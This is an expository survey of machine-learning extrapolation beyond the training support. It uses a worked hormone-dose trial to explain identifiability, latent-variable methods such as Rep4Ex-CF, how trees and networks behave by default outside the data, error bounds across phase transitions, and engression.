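# Extrapolation beyond the training support by learned representations: when it holds and how it degrades

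## The prediction problem and its terms

Extrapolation is prediction at input values outside those that can occur in the training data. Some machine-learning methods approach it through learned representations, which are meant to recover a few hidden variables behind complicated measurements such as images or gene counts. If the input affects those variables in a simple way, often linearly, the method can extend that relation past the observed range and use it to predict the outcome. *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation* (Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2023) presents assumptions under which this succeeds and a method based on them, Rep4Ex-CF.

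In a drug trial, doctors give each patient a hormone dose drawn at random between 0 and 1, and later record a symptom score. The average score is 1 near dose 0 and 5 near dose 1, and the curve between them bends upwards. The difficulty is predicting the average score at dose 3, when no patient received more than 1.

Suppose the true average at dose a is 4a² + 1, which nobody running the trial knows. The average at dose 3 is then 37. The best straight line through the results between 0 and 1 predicts about 12. A random forest, which averages training cases close to the new one, predicts about 5, because the closest cases are all near dose 1. A neural network might predict almost anything. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, plot the same behaviour for a cubic curve with training inputs between −2 and 2. Outside that range, the linear model's predictions continue in a straight line,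 the forest's stay flat, and the network's drift away from the curve, even though the network fits the training data almost perfectly. In the drug trial, a quadratic would give the right prediction at dose 3, but many other curves match that quadratic between 0 and 1 and differ from it at higher doses, and the trial results give no basis for choosing among them.

### Inside and outside the training support

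The training support is the set of input values that can occur in the training data. More exactly, a value belongs to the support if every neighbourhood around it has positive probability. In the trial, the support is the interval from 0 to 1. No patient received dose 0.437, but predicting the score there is still interpolation, because a large enough trial would include doses arbitrarily close to it. Predicting the score at dose 3 is extrapolation, because the trial includes no doses above 1.

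Definitions of extrapolation differ when a model has several inputs. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) start from the definition that a point is extrapolation if it lies outside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest shape without dents that contains every training point. They argue that in more than about 100 dimensions new points almost never fall inside the hull, so this definition is a poor guide to how well a model generalises. *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences* (2019) instead counts a point as extrapolation if at least one of its features lies outside that feature's training range.

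Suppose a trial tests two drugs separately, each at doses from 0 to 1. The joint dose (0.3, 0.3) lies inside both the hull and the box, while (1, 1) lies inside the box but outside the hull. Neither lies in the support, since no patient took both drugs. The support is the definition that matters for theory, because we can learn the average outcome at a given input from data only if that input lies in the support.

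The two-drug trial also raises a different problem from the one about dose 3, because each drug's dose is familiar and only the combination is new. Researchers call prediction in such cases compositional generalisation. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2023) defines it by requiring that every component in the test data also occur somewhere in training. A typical case, from *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues, 2025), is predicting the effect of disabling two genes at once from data on each gene disabled alone. Compositional generalisation is attractive because the training data need not cover every combination. In the setting of *Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation* (Aragam,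 Lyu and Yang, 2026), shifting d factors one at a time takes d + 1 training environments, while there are 2^d possible combinations of shifted and unshifted factors.

New combinations are not always easier to predict than values beyond the training range. Wiedemer and colleagues trained an ordinary network to draw pictures of two simple shapes from a list of their properties. In the training pictures, one of the shapes was always in a standard form. On pictures like these, the network scored an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Over all combinations, it scored −0.50. A network that drew each shape separately and then overlaid them scored 0.95 on the same test. This method requires having seen every shape in training, and it does not help with a value beyond the range, such as dose 3. Aragam and colleagues likewise distinguish a larger shift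 along one factor from a new combination of factors, although their guarantee covers both.

*Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) groups earlier research in a similar way, into studies of new combinations, studies of regression beyond the training range that omit hidden variables, and the approach of Saengkyongam and colleagues, which centres on hidden variables. Its own method uses one or more samples from outside the support, which the drug trial does not provide.

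### Hidden variables and the functions that recover them

The hormone dose affects symptoms only by raising the hormone level in the patient's body. If nobody measures that level, it is a hidden variable, also called a latent. The clinic may instead have a panel of blood readings, each of which depends on the hormone level in some complicated way. The unknown function that turns hidden variables into observed features is called the mixing function. For a photograph, the hidden variables might be an object's position and colour, and the mixing function turns them into pixels.

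A representation is a numerical summary of the data that ideally captures such variables. An encoder is a function that computes the representation from the observed features, and a decoder is a function that maps it back to the features. An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder, usually neural networks, trained together so that the decoder's output matches the encoder's input. The representation normally has far fewer numbers than the input, so the autoencoder cannot succeed by copying.

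A summary can allow perfect reconstruction and still be wrong. Suppose the hormone level rises by 2 for each unit of dose, and the encoder returns the cube of the level. The decoder can take the cube root and reconstruct the data perfectly. But the summary now rises with the cube of the dose, so a straight line fitted to it on doses from 0 to 1 will be far off at 3. Moran and Aragam (2025) explain in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* that, without further restrictions, any invertible scrambling of the hidden variables fits the data equally well if the decoder is changed to match. The hidden variables of a plain autoencoder are therefore not identifiable. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data, together with the assumptions, would determine it uniquely, or up to a harmless change such as a different choice of units.

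### Interventions and confounding

An intervention, written do(A = a), sets the variable A to the value a from outside, overriding whatever would normally determine it. It needs its own notation because setting a variable to a value can lead to different probabilities than observing that value. For example, the probability of a storm is high given a low barometer reading, but pushing the needle down by hand does not change the probability of a storm.

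In the drug trial the two ideas coincide because a lottery assigned the doses. Patients who drew 0.8 do not differ systematically from patients who drew 0.2, so the average score among those who received a dose equals the average that would result from giving that dose to everyone. This holds only for doses in the support. No patients received a dose of 3, so there is no group whose average score could be used to estimate the result of giving everyone that dose.

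Confounding arises when one cause affects two things, creating an association between them. It is unobserved if nobody measures that cause. For example, an undiagnosed illness might raise a patient's hormone level and separately make the symptoms worse. Patients with high levels will then have worse symptoms than the hormone alone would produce. Randomising the dose does not remove this confounding, because it sets only the dose and the illness can still affect the hormone level. Unless stated otherwise, "unobserved confounding" refers to confounding by an unmeasured common cause of the hidden variables and the outcome.

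It matters, then, which variable is being set. *Learning Treatment Representations for Downstream Instrumental Variable Regression* (2025) treats the hidden variable as the treatment and studies the effect of changing it, which makes confounding central to the problem. Saengkyongam and colleagues consider only interventions on the dose, but they still have to deal with confounding because their prediction at dose 3 relies on the effect of the hidden variables on the outcome.

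### A model in four lines

Saengkyongam and colleagues assume that the data arise as follows.

- A is exogenous
- Z = M0·A + V
- X = g0(Z)
- Y = l(Z) + U

A is the action, the quantity that an experimenter can set. It is exogenous if it arises independently of U and V, the two sources of variation defined below. Assigning A by lottery makes it exogenous, but it is not exogenous if, for example, a doctor gives larger doses to sicker patients.

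Z stands for the hidden variables, and the strongest assumption is that the action shifts Z linearly, at a rate given by an unknown matrix M0 (in the trial, a single number). V is the variation in Z that the action doesn't explain. It differs from patient to patient but has the same spread at every dose. M0 must allow the actions to shift Z in every direction, which requires at least as many actions as hidden variables. V must also be able to take any value, so that a few patients on ordinary doses have levels typical of much larger doses.

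The linear model can accommodate some nonlinear relationships. If the level rises with the logarithm of the dose and the analyst knows this in advance, the analyst can define A as that logarithm. If the physically meaningful quantity is a nonlinear but invertible function of M0·A + V, the mixing function can include the nonlinearity. The model does rule out an unknown nonlinearity in the effect of the dose before V is added.

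X stands for the observed features. The function g0 is unknown and may be very nonlinear, but it must be one-to-one, so that different hidden values always give different features. There is also no measurement noise, so X completely determines Z. Many related models allow noise. Moran and Aragam write the general problem with a noise term added to the features, and Aragam and colleagues keep that term in their proofs. Von Kügelgen and colleagues include a noisy decoder in their model but prove their main theorems for a noiseless one. Real instruments are noisy, so the noiseless assumption is at best an approximation.

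The outcome Y is an unknown, possibly nonlinear function l of the hidden variables, plus a remainder U with mean zero. The action affects Y only through the hidden variables. This assumption would fail if the injection itself caused pain in proportion to the dose. U and V may depend on each other, which is how unobserved confounding enters the model. In the example, the undiagnosed illness raises both.

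The target is E[Y | do(A = a\*)], the average outcome if everyone received a\*, for an a\* outside the support. Setting A leaves U and V as they were, and U averages out, so

E[Y | do(A = a\*)] = E[l(M0·a\* + V)].

For the trial, let Z be the distance of a patient's hormone level from the normal value, and let symptoms grow with the square of that distance, so that l(z) = z². With M0 = 2 and a V of mean 0 and variance 1, the right-hand side is the average of (2a\* + V)², which is 4a\*² + 1. This is the curve from the beginning, a parabola in the dose even though the hormone level changes linearly with the dose. Someone who knew M0, l and the distribution of V could calculate the value at dose 3. Rep4Ex-CF is meant to estimate equivalents of all three, using an encoder and then a regression that corrects for confounding.

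### Three kinds of failure

A wrong prediction at dose 3 can have quite different causes, and they call for different remedies.

Identification failure means that the data do not determine the answer. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Concept Modulation Models* that two models can agree under every observed condition and disagree under unseen ones. Data from more patients at the same doses will not resolve this disagreement, and recovering the hidden variables does not always resolve it either. Von Kügelgen and colleagues give an example with two hidden variables and three genes, in which data on two of the genes are enough to recover the hidden variables up to a rotation or reflection. The effect of disabling the third gene is still completely undetermined, because no training condition involved it.

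Misspecification means the assumed model is wrong. Suppose the gut stops absorbing the hormone above dose 1.5. The average level then stays at 3 for all higher doses, and the true score at dose 3 is 10. A method that relied on the straight line would still predict 37, and no result from doses between 0 and 1 could reveal the error. Only assumptions can resolve identification failure, and each one that extends beyond the support risks misspecification.

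Estimation failure occurs when the assumptions hold and determine the answer, but the sample is too small or training settles on a poor solution. According to *Beyond identifiability* (2026), even basic questions, such as whether estimates approach the truth as the data grow, are poorly understood for causal representation learning, the field to which these methods belong. Moran and Aragam add that the training problem is highly nonconvex, so an optimiser can get stuck in many places. Aragam and colleagues have since proved a finite-sample guarantee for one class of neural networks, when the hidden variables are Gaussian and each training environment shifts one of them. The guarantee applies to a network whose fit is close to the best possible, but it does not show that ordinary training finds such a network.

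The causes of failure are easier to separate in simulations than in real systems, because whoever writes the simulation can make the assumed model true. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) tested three methods on a tightly controlled optical experiment. The study checked the training losses and searched widely over settings, but could not attribute the failures to a single cause. It concluded that misspecification and poor optimisation probably both contributed.

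## Why a good fit inside the training range leaves predictions outside it open

Many curves fit the drug trial's results, and how far apart they can be at dose 3 depends on which curves we are willing to consider. Shen and Meinshausen turn this into a number, the extrapolation uncertainty of a class of functions F:

U(δ) = sup |f(x) − f′(x)|, over all x within distance δ of the training support and all pairs f, f′ in F that are equal everywhere on the support.

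Here "sup" means the largest gap, or the limit that the gaps approach if there is no largest one.

### Linear, Lipschitz and monotone functions

For linear functions, U is 0, because the difference between two straight lines is a straight line, and if it is zero from dose 0 to dose 1, it is zero everywhere. With several inputs, U is 0 only if the training data vary in every direction. If every patient in a two-drug trial took equal doses of both drugs, we could add any multiple of the difference between the doses to the prediction without changing the fit, so U would be infinite.

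The same argument gives U = 0 for quadratics, or for polynomials of any fixed degree. A prediction can still be wrong when U = 0. The class of straight lines does not contain the true curve, so the best line predicts about 12 at dose 3 instead of 37.

A function is L-Lipschitz if its output changes by at most L per unit change in input. If a point x is at distance δ from the nearest support point, two L-Lipschitz functions that agree at that support point can each change by at most Lδ between it and x, so their values at x differ by at most 2Lδ. They differ by exactly this much if one rises at slope L from the edge of the support and the other falls at slope L, so the largest possible gap is U(δ) = 2Lδ.

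In the trial, the slope of the true curve reaches 8 at dose 1, where the average score is 5. An analyst who took L = 8 from the data would conclude that the average at dose 3 lies between −11 and 21. The true value, 37, is outside this interval because the curve keeps getting steeper, reaching a slope of 24 at dose 3. With L = 24, the interval contains the true value, but it runs from −43 to 53.

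For monotone functions, U is infinite. If we add c times the distance past dose 1 to any increasing function, starting at dose 1, the result is still increasing for every positive c, so the gap can be as large as we like. Monotonicity does give a lower bound. If a higher dose never lowers the score, the average at dose 3 is at least 5. U is still infinite because it measures only the width of the range of possible answers, and this range has no upper bound.

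### Two models that agree between 0 and 1

The hidden-variable model restricts the curve in another way, by requiring the action to shift the hidden variable linearly. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that this is not enough if the analyst uses only the average outcome at each action. They construct two models that meet the requirement. In both, A is uniform between 0 and 1, Z = −A + V, and V can take any value. The outcome is U, plus 1 if Z falls in a certain interval, where U is now the outcome's remainder, with mean zero. The interval runs from −1 to 1 in the first model and from −2 to 0 in the second.

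The average outcome under do(A = a) is therefore the probability that Z falls in the interval. In the first model this happens when V lies between a − 1 and a + 1, and in the second when V lies between a − 2 and a. The two models also give V different probability densities.

| | Density of V in the middle | Below the middle | Above the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 1/12 from −4 to 2 | ¼·exp(v + 4) | ¼·exp(−(v − 2)) |
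| Second model | 1/24 from −5 to −2, then 1/12 from −2 to 1 | (5/16)·exp(v + 5) | (5/16)·exp(−(v − 1)) |

For any a between 0 and 1, the first model's window for V lies between −1 and 2, where the density is 1/12. The window has width 2, so the average outcome is 2/12 = 1/6. The second model's window lies between −2 and 1, where the density is also 1/12, and the average is again 1/6. An analyst would see the same flat line in both cases.

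At a = −2.5, the first model's window runs from −3.5 to −1.5. The density there is still 1/12, so the average stays at 1/6. The second model's window runs from −4.5 to −2.5, where the density is 1/24, so the average falls to 1/12. The same two values hold for every a between −3 and −2. (For the first model, the published proof mistakenly integrates the exponential that applies only below −4 and gets a value of at least 1/2. Its conclusion still holds, since 1/6 and 1/12 differ.) The models also differ above the training range, with averages of about 0.22 and 0.27 at a = 3.

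We can make the gap as large as we like by scaling up the interval's contribution to the outcome in both models. For example, if we multiply it by 1,200, the averages still agree inside the range, at 200, but at a = −2.5 they are 200 and 100. So the extrapolation uncertainty of the curves this model allows is infinite.

Looking at the whole distribution of outcomes instead of the average would not help here either. U is independent of V in the construction, and if U has the same distribution in both models, the outcomes have identical distributions at every action between 0 and 1. Engression, Shen and Meinshausen's method for fitting whole distributions, needs further assumptions such as monotonicity, which these outcome functions violate. The models do differ in the hidden variable V, which falls between −4 and −2 with probability 1/6 in the first model and 1/12 in the second. Anyone who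 could observe Z, or features that determine it, would see the difference.

### Curves that almost agree

Two curves that differ slightly over the training range can be indistinguishable given finite, noisy data. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit on how well any procedure can choose between two candidate curves. Let ε be the root-mean-square difference between the curves over the training inputs, n the number of observations and σ the standard deviation of the noise. For at least one of the two curves, the probability of choosing it when it is true is at most Φ(√n·ε/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This limit applies to cross-validation and every other model selection method that uses only data from the training range.

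For example, with ε = 0.01, σ = 1 and 1,000 patients, the limit is about 56%, barely better than a coin toss. Reaching 97.5% would take at least 150,000 patients. More data helps here, unlike in the case of exact agreement, but the number of patients needed grows with the square of σ/ε.

Aguilar and colleagues compare a sine wave with a ninth-degree polynomial that stays within 1.1% of it from −π to π but diverges widely from it between π and 3π. A neural network trained on noiseless values of the sine had an error of 0.3% inside the training range and 155.9% outside it. An identical network given sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x had an error of 0.3% in both regions. These inputs repeat, so their values beyond π match values from training, and the network only has to interpolate. Choosing them required already knowing that the target was periodic.

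A wrong assumption can fit the data inside the range as well as a correct one. The study also used TimesFM, a forecasting model that Google pretrained on many time series. On data from the sine, its error outside the range was 8.9%. On data from the polynomial, it predicted something close to a sine wave, and its error against the polynomial was 99.8%.

### What trees, kernels and networks do by default

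Every fitted model makes some prediction at dose 3, and when the data don't determine that prediction, the model's construction does. A regression tree, the building block of a random forest, splits the dose range into intervals and predicts the average training outcome in each. All doses above the highest split fall in one interval, so the tree predicts the same outcome at dose 3 as at a dose just under 1.

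Kernel methods predict from the similarity between a new input and each training input. If similarity fades with distance, as it does for the common Gaussian kernel, predictions far from the data return to a default value. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) modifies trees to use this behavior. Outside the training range, the tree's prediction moves from the interval's average towards the default of a Gaussian process, a kernel method that also estimates uncertainty. The estimated uncertainty grows as well. Kernels with polynomial or periodic parts can instead continue a trend or a cycle.

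Shen and Meinshausen trained neural networks to predict one air pollutant from another, using only data from the lowest quarter of the predictor's values. They varied the number of layers from 3 to 9 and trained each version ten times from different random starting weights. The networks' predictions were similar inside the training range but varied widely beyond it, especially among the deeper networks.

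Earlier theory shows some regularity in predictions outside the training range. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Such a network computes a function made of finitely many linear pieces, so it eventually becomes linear along any ray from the origin. For infinitely wide two-layer networks trained in very small steps, Xu and colleagues prove that the slope at distance t along a ray is within about 1/t of its final value. In their experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted the predictions outside the training range with an R² above 0.99.

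ReLU networks therefore fail on most curved targets outside the training range, and the experiments confirmed this for quadratics, cosines and square roots. In the drug trial, a network that continued in a straight line from dose 1, with the true curve's slope at that point, would predict 21 at dose 3. Linear extrapolation is also consistent with the spread in the air-pollution example, since straight lines with slightly different slopes move apart.

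The network can extrapolate poorly even when the target is linear. Xu and colleagues prove that it recovers a linear function if the training support covers every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors were much larger when they held one input constant or restricted some inputs to one sign. A ReLU network needs data on both sides of the origin because it can bend there, whereas a linear model needs only enough variation in the inputs to fix its slope.

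### Does the output grow or settle to a constant?

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight image and text datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as blurred photographs or sketches. Here, by contrast, the predictions tended towards a constant, usually close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input. For squared error, that best prediction is the average training outcome, which would be about 2.3 in the drug trial.

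Kang and colleagues attribute this to trained layers responding strongly to only a few directions in their input. Unfamiliar images line up less well with these directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's fixed bias terms dominate the output. They confirmed the shrinkage in networks trained on digits and photographs. However, they found that images deliberately altered to fool a digit classifier produced larger signals and predictions further from the constant. A network that estimated age from faces reverted towards the constant when the photographs were blurred, but it predicted higher and higher ages with speckled noise, perhaps because the uneven texture resembled wrinkles.

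The two results are compatible because they concern different ways of leaving the training data. Xu and colleagues let an input grow without limit in a fixed direction. Kang and colleagues make inputs less like the training data without making them much larger, and their theory limits the inputs' size. Both patterns can occur in one network. The theory of Kang and colleagues starts from ReLU networks without bias terms, where doubling the input doubles the output. The output is therefore linear along every ray from the origin, as Xu and colleagues would predict, but for inputs of a fixed size it can be close to zero in directions that the training data did not use. The result of Xu and colleagues is the relevant one for dose 3, where a single number leaves its range.

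Later work has mostly refined this division:

- Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, point out that the theorem of Xu and colleagues is about ReLU units and does not automatically extend to smooth ones. They tested GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU. A single GELU unit flattens out on one side, but a whole network of them diverged on both.
- Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, finds an exception for the idealised ReLU networks of Xu and colleagues. If the unseen point lies close to the origin, the prediction there is quadratic.
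- *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) concerns pretrained models that read a whole table of training examples along with each query. If a query is so remote that the model weights all examples about equally, the model gives the same answer to every such query. Aguilar and colleagues observed something similar in TabPFN, a model of this kind. With training inputs from 1 to 2 and a target of x², its predictions up to 10 stayed within the range of the training outcomes, even after a logarithmic transformation that makes the relation a straight line.

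*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) gives a reason why distance from the training data alone is a poor guide to how large the error will be. A network trained on handwritten digits recognised some printed digits fairly well and others badly. It did better on printed digits for which the gradients of its output with respect to its weights were similar to those for the training examples.

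Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, note that nonlinear models, even two-layer networks, have no guarantee outside the training support without assumptions about both the function and the new inputs. They prove a guarantee for functions of the form f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, where each term can be any function of its input. Each input must keep roughly the same distribution as in training, but the inputs may occur in new combinations. The inputs must also not be too strongly correlated in training, as the doses of two drugs would be if they were always given in equal amounts.

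If the effects of the two drugs tested separately are additive, we can predict the effect of the joint dose (0.3, 0.3) by summing them. This prediction would fail if the drugs interact. Additivity also doesn't help us predict the effect of dose 3, which changes the distribution of a single input.

### Error bounds across phase transitions

A quadratic is the right kind of curve for the drug trial, and quadratics have zero extrapolation uncertainty. Yet a small error inside the range can still become a large one outside it. Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026), in *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, measure this with the transfer coefficient, the mean squared error in the extrapolation region divided by that in the training region. Its worst case over a class of functions F is

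Γ = sup E_Q[g(x)²] / E_P[g(x)²], over all nonzero g in F,

where P is the distribution of training inputs and Q that of the new inputs. If the difference between the true function and the fitted one belongs to F, the error on Q is at most Γ times the error on P.

For functions that are weighted sums of fixed features, such as 1, x and x², Γ can be computed from the inputs alone, without outcomes from either region. If φ(x) is the vector of features, A = E_Q[φφᵀ] and B = E_P[φφᵀ], then Γ is the largest λ for which Aw = λBw has a nonzero solution w. That w gives the combination of features whose error grows most.

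For uniform doses between 0 and 1 and a prediction at dose 3, Γ is 76 for straight lines, 6,921 for quadratics and about 6 billion for polynomials of degree five. The possible error grows with the square root of Γ, so a typical error of 0.1 inside the range could become 0.9, 8.3 or 7,800 at dose 3. Richer classes are more likely to contain the true curve, but they amplify small errors far more.

Wei and colleagues tested the approach on five physical systems whose behaviour changes at a critical point, as when a heated magnet loses its magnetisation. They trained each method on one side of the critical point and tested it on the other. Besides polynomials and Gaussian processes, they used random Fourier features, which are sums of cosines with randomly chosen frequencies and approximate a kernel method. The average errors on the unseen side are given below as percentages of the standard deviation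 of the true values there.

| System | Polynomial | Random Fourier features | Gaussian process | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet (formula) | 7.8 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 28.8 |
| Mixture of two liquids (formula) | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 36.5 |
| Electron coupled to a crystal lattice (simulation) | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 39.5 |
| Fluid heated from below (simulation) | 11.2 | 16.1 | 13.5 | 9.8 |
| Superconductor (measurements) | 11.9 | 12.0 | 5.4 | 23.1 |

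The methods learn a smooth quantity, which helps explain how they can extrapolate across a phase transition. For the magnet, this quantity is the energy as a function of temperature and magnetisation. The abrupt change appears only when one finds the magnetisation with the lowest energy at each temperature.

The heated fluid is the exception in the table, but it also fits the pattern of default behaviour. On the unseen side the fluid is still, and its temperature profile no longer depends on the strength of the heating. The network's tanh units level off outside the training range, so its default output also levels off there, which happened to be nearly right. The network still misplaced the critical point by 10.8%, compared with 2.1% to 5.0% for the other methods.

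Wei and colleagues also study how errors grow as the training region moves away from the critical point. For polynomials of degree d, an older bound grows as the (2d + 1)th power of the size of the smallest box that contains both regions. They prove a power-law bound for random Fourier features too, with exponent 2(k − 1), where k is the number of distinct frequencies, counting positive and negative ones separately. Cosines are bounded, so error growth with these features also has a cap that does not depend on distance, though the cap may be very large. The measured growth roughly followed power laws for several of the systems, and levelled off for the electron with random Fourier features. The bound from the matrix calculation stayed above the measured coefficient on all five systems and was many orders of magnitude tighter than the older bounds.

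All of these bounds assume that the difference between the true and fitted functions belongs to the chosen class. That assumption holds exactly only for the magnet, whose energy is a polynomial. For the other four systems, Wei and colleagues rely on the smoothness of the physics, and they found empirically that the bound works. The bound does not cover Gaussian processes, which have infinitely many features. The Gaussian processes' own uncertainty estimates rose where the errors rose, but were too small.

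If the assumption fails, for example because the gut stops absorbing the hormone above dose 1.5, the bound can be badly wrong. A quadratic fitted to unlimited data has no error between doses 0 and 1, so the bound on its error at dose 3 is zero, but the actual error is 27.

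## How hidden variation carries information past the training range

Suppose the clinic can measure each patient's hormone level directly. The trial then records the dose A, the level Z and the symptom score Y for every patient, which makes it much easier to predict the average score at dose 3. If the clinic has only a panel of blood readings, it must first recover the hormone level from them, but the rest of the argument is the same.

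### New doses, familiar levels

The prediction relies on the identity E[Y | do(A = a\*)] = E[l(M0·a\* + V)]. It holds because setting the dose changes neither U, which averages zero, nor V, which keeps the distribution it had among the trial's patients.

We can learn everything on the right-hand side from ordinary doses. M0 is the slope when we regress the level on the dose, and V is the residual, Z − M0·A. We get the function l by regressing the score on the level, with V as a second input if an unmeasured illness may affect both.

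In the trial, M0 is 2, so the levels at dose 3 centre on 6. A patient on dose 1 whose level is 4 units above the average for that dose also has a level of 6, and so a score of 36 apart from U. If enough trial patients have such levels, we know how patients would score at dose 3, although nobody received it. This requires a naturally high level to have the same effect on symptoms as one raised by the drug.

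A regression of the score on the dose averages over V and loses this information, so it cannot distinguish the two models that Saengkyongam and colleagues constructed.

### The support condition

The argument works for a dose a\* if every level that could occur at that dose could also occur in the trial. Saengkyongam and colleagues write this as

M0·a\* + supp(V) ⊆ M0·supp(A) + supp(V),

where supp means support, and adding two sets means adding every element of one to every element of the other. The left side contains the possible levels at dose a\*, and the right side contains the possible levels in the trial. If V can take any value, the right side contains every level and the condition holds for every dose.

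If V ranges over a bounded interval, the condition fails for every dose above 1, however wide the interval is. For example, if V is uniform between −2 and 2, the levels in the trial run from −2 to 4, while at dose 1.5 they would run from 1 to 5. A quarter of the patients at that dose would have levels above 4, where the trial has no data. If scores must lie between 0 and 100, the average score at that dose could fall anywhere in a 25-point range. Without such limits, it could be anything. Letting V range from −10 to 10 reduces the unseen share to 5%.

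Bounded variation can still fill gaps within the range. Suppose the trial gave only doses 0 and 1, so that dose 0.5 lies outside the support. If V ranges from −1 to 1, the trial's levels cover everything from −1 to 3. Dose 0.5 produces levels between 0 and 2, so it meets the condition, and we can predict its average score if there is no confounding.

Some new combinations can be predicted without V. For example, the trial may have tested two drugs separately, each up to dose 1, and found that each raises the same hormone by 2 per unit. If their effects add, the joint dose (0.3, 0.3) raises the hormone by 1.2, the same as a dose of 0.6 of either drug alone, which is within the tested range.

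### How many observations lie that far out

The support condition concerns what can happen, so it treats a level that occurs once in a billion patients like any other. A real sample has a much shorter reach. Let A be uniform between −1 and 1, let V be standard normal, and let M0 be 1. The probability that a training point has Z above z is

P(Z > z) = ½·[ψ(z − 1) − ψ(z + 1)], with ψ(t) = φ(t) − t·(1 − Φ(t)),

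where φ is the normal density and Φ the cumulative distribution. The table compares the expected number of such points among 10,000 observations with the share of the distribution of Z that lies above z when we set A to 3 or to 5.

| Z above | Expected training points | Share at a\* = 3 | Share at a\* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 415 | 84% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 42 | 50% | 98% |
| 4 | 1.9 | 16% | 84% |
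| 5 | 0.04 | 2% | 50% |

For a\* = 3, half of the target distribution lies above 3, where we expect about 42 training points. That may be enough for a rough estimate if l is smooth, but the top sixth of the distribution depends on about two observations. For a\* = 5, half lies above 5, and about 96% of samples of this size contain no point there. We would need about 12 million observations to expect 42 there.

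If V is normal, dose 3 in the hormone trial is exactly as hard to predict as a\* = 5. Average levels in the trial run from 0 to 2, and dose 3 moves the average to 6, four standard deviations of V above the top of that range. A trial with 10,000 patients would probably include nobody with a level above 6. The function fitted to the levels would then itself have to extrapolate, so its default behaviour would determine much of the prediction, as it does for a curve fitted to the doses. An analyst who knew that scores grow with the square of the level could still predict well, but that knowledge would not come from V.

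With more hidden variation, the training data carry information further past the training range. In the example, doubling the standard deviation of V raises the expected number of training points above 5 from 0.04 to 81.

### Engression

Shen and Meinshausen use the same mechanism without measuring the hidden variable. They compare two kinds of regression model:

- the post-additive noise model, Y = g(X) + η
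- the pre-additive noise model, Y = g(X + η)

Here X is the regression input, so it corresponds to the dose, not the blood readings. In the post-additive model, the outcome is g(X) plus noise, so outcomes at doses up to 1 contain no information about g at higher doses. In the pre-additive model, the outcome is g(X + η), so a patient on dose 1 with η = 0.5 has the outcome g(1.5). X + η therefore corresponds to Z, and g to l.

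We cannot observe η, but if g is increasing, patients at the same dose rank in the same order by outcome as by η. The patient at the 80th percentile of the outcome is therefore also at the 80th percentile of η. Suppose the 80th percentile of the outcome at dose 0.5 equals the 70th percentile at dose 0.7. The shifted inputs must then be equal, so the 80th percentile of η is 0.2 above its 70th. We can infer the distribution of η from many such comparisons, then use the upper percentiles of the outcome near dose 1 to estimate g beyond 1.

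This requires fitting the whole distribution of outcomes at each input. Engression does so with a neural network that takes the input and a random number ε and returns a random outcome g(X, ε). Training minimises the energy loss,

E[ |Y − g(X, ε)| − ½·|g(X, ε) − g(X, ε′)| ],

where ε and ε′ are independent draws. The first term penalises distance from the observed outcome, and the second rewards spread among the model's own draws. If the outcome at some dose is 0 or 10 with equal probability, a model that always returns one value between them has a loss of 5. A model that returns 0 and 10 equally often has a loss of 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. In general, only the true distribution reaches the minimum.

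The main theorem uses a distributional version of extrapolation uncertainty, defined as the largest distance, within a given distance of the support, between the outcome distributions of two models that agree at every training input. Shen and Meinshausen assume that every candidate g is strictly monotone and twice differentiable, and that the noise can be arbitrarily large in both directions. The uncertainty is then zero at every distance from the support for pre-additive models and infinite for post-additive ones. Post-additive models have zero uncertainty only if the function class itself does, as the class of linear functions does. Fitting the whole distribution is also essential, because if we fit only the mean or a single percentile, the uncertainty for monotone functions is infinite even when the data come from a pre-additive model.

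The theorem does not cover the hormone trial, because scores rise on both sides of the normal level and the remainder U adds noise after the function. Neither assumption is needed if the level is measured. However, Shen and Meinshausen give an example where extrapolation is possible with noise both before and after the function, and *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) uses this combined form to model text.

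### How far bounded noise reaches

Since any finite sample has a limited range, Shen and Meinshausen also analyse symmetric noise between −η_max and η_max, with training inputs covering all values up to x_max. They assume the true model is pre-additive with a nonlinear, strictly monotone g. With unlimited data, engression then recovers g up to x_max + η_max, so a wider noise range allows it to extrapolate further.

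How far engression can extrapolate depends on what we want to predict. It recovers the α-quantile of the outcome up to x_max + η_max − Q_α(η), where Q_α(η) is the α-quantile of the noise. If the noise is uniform between −1 and 1, the median is correct up to 1 unit past x_max, the 90th percentile up to 0.2 units and the 10th percentile up to 1.8 units.

The mean cannot be determined exactly at any distance past the edge of the training range, for the same reason that bounded V fails the support condition. It includes the cases with the largest noise, whose shifted inputs leave the known part of g as soon as the input passes the edge. The uncertainty starts small, however. If the slope of g is positive and at most L, ordinary regression has uncertainty Lδ at distance δ, because two such functions can separate at a rate of at most L.

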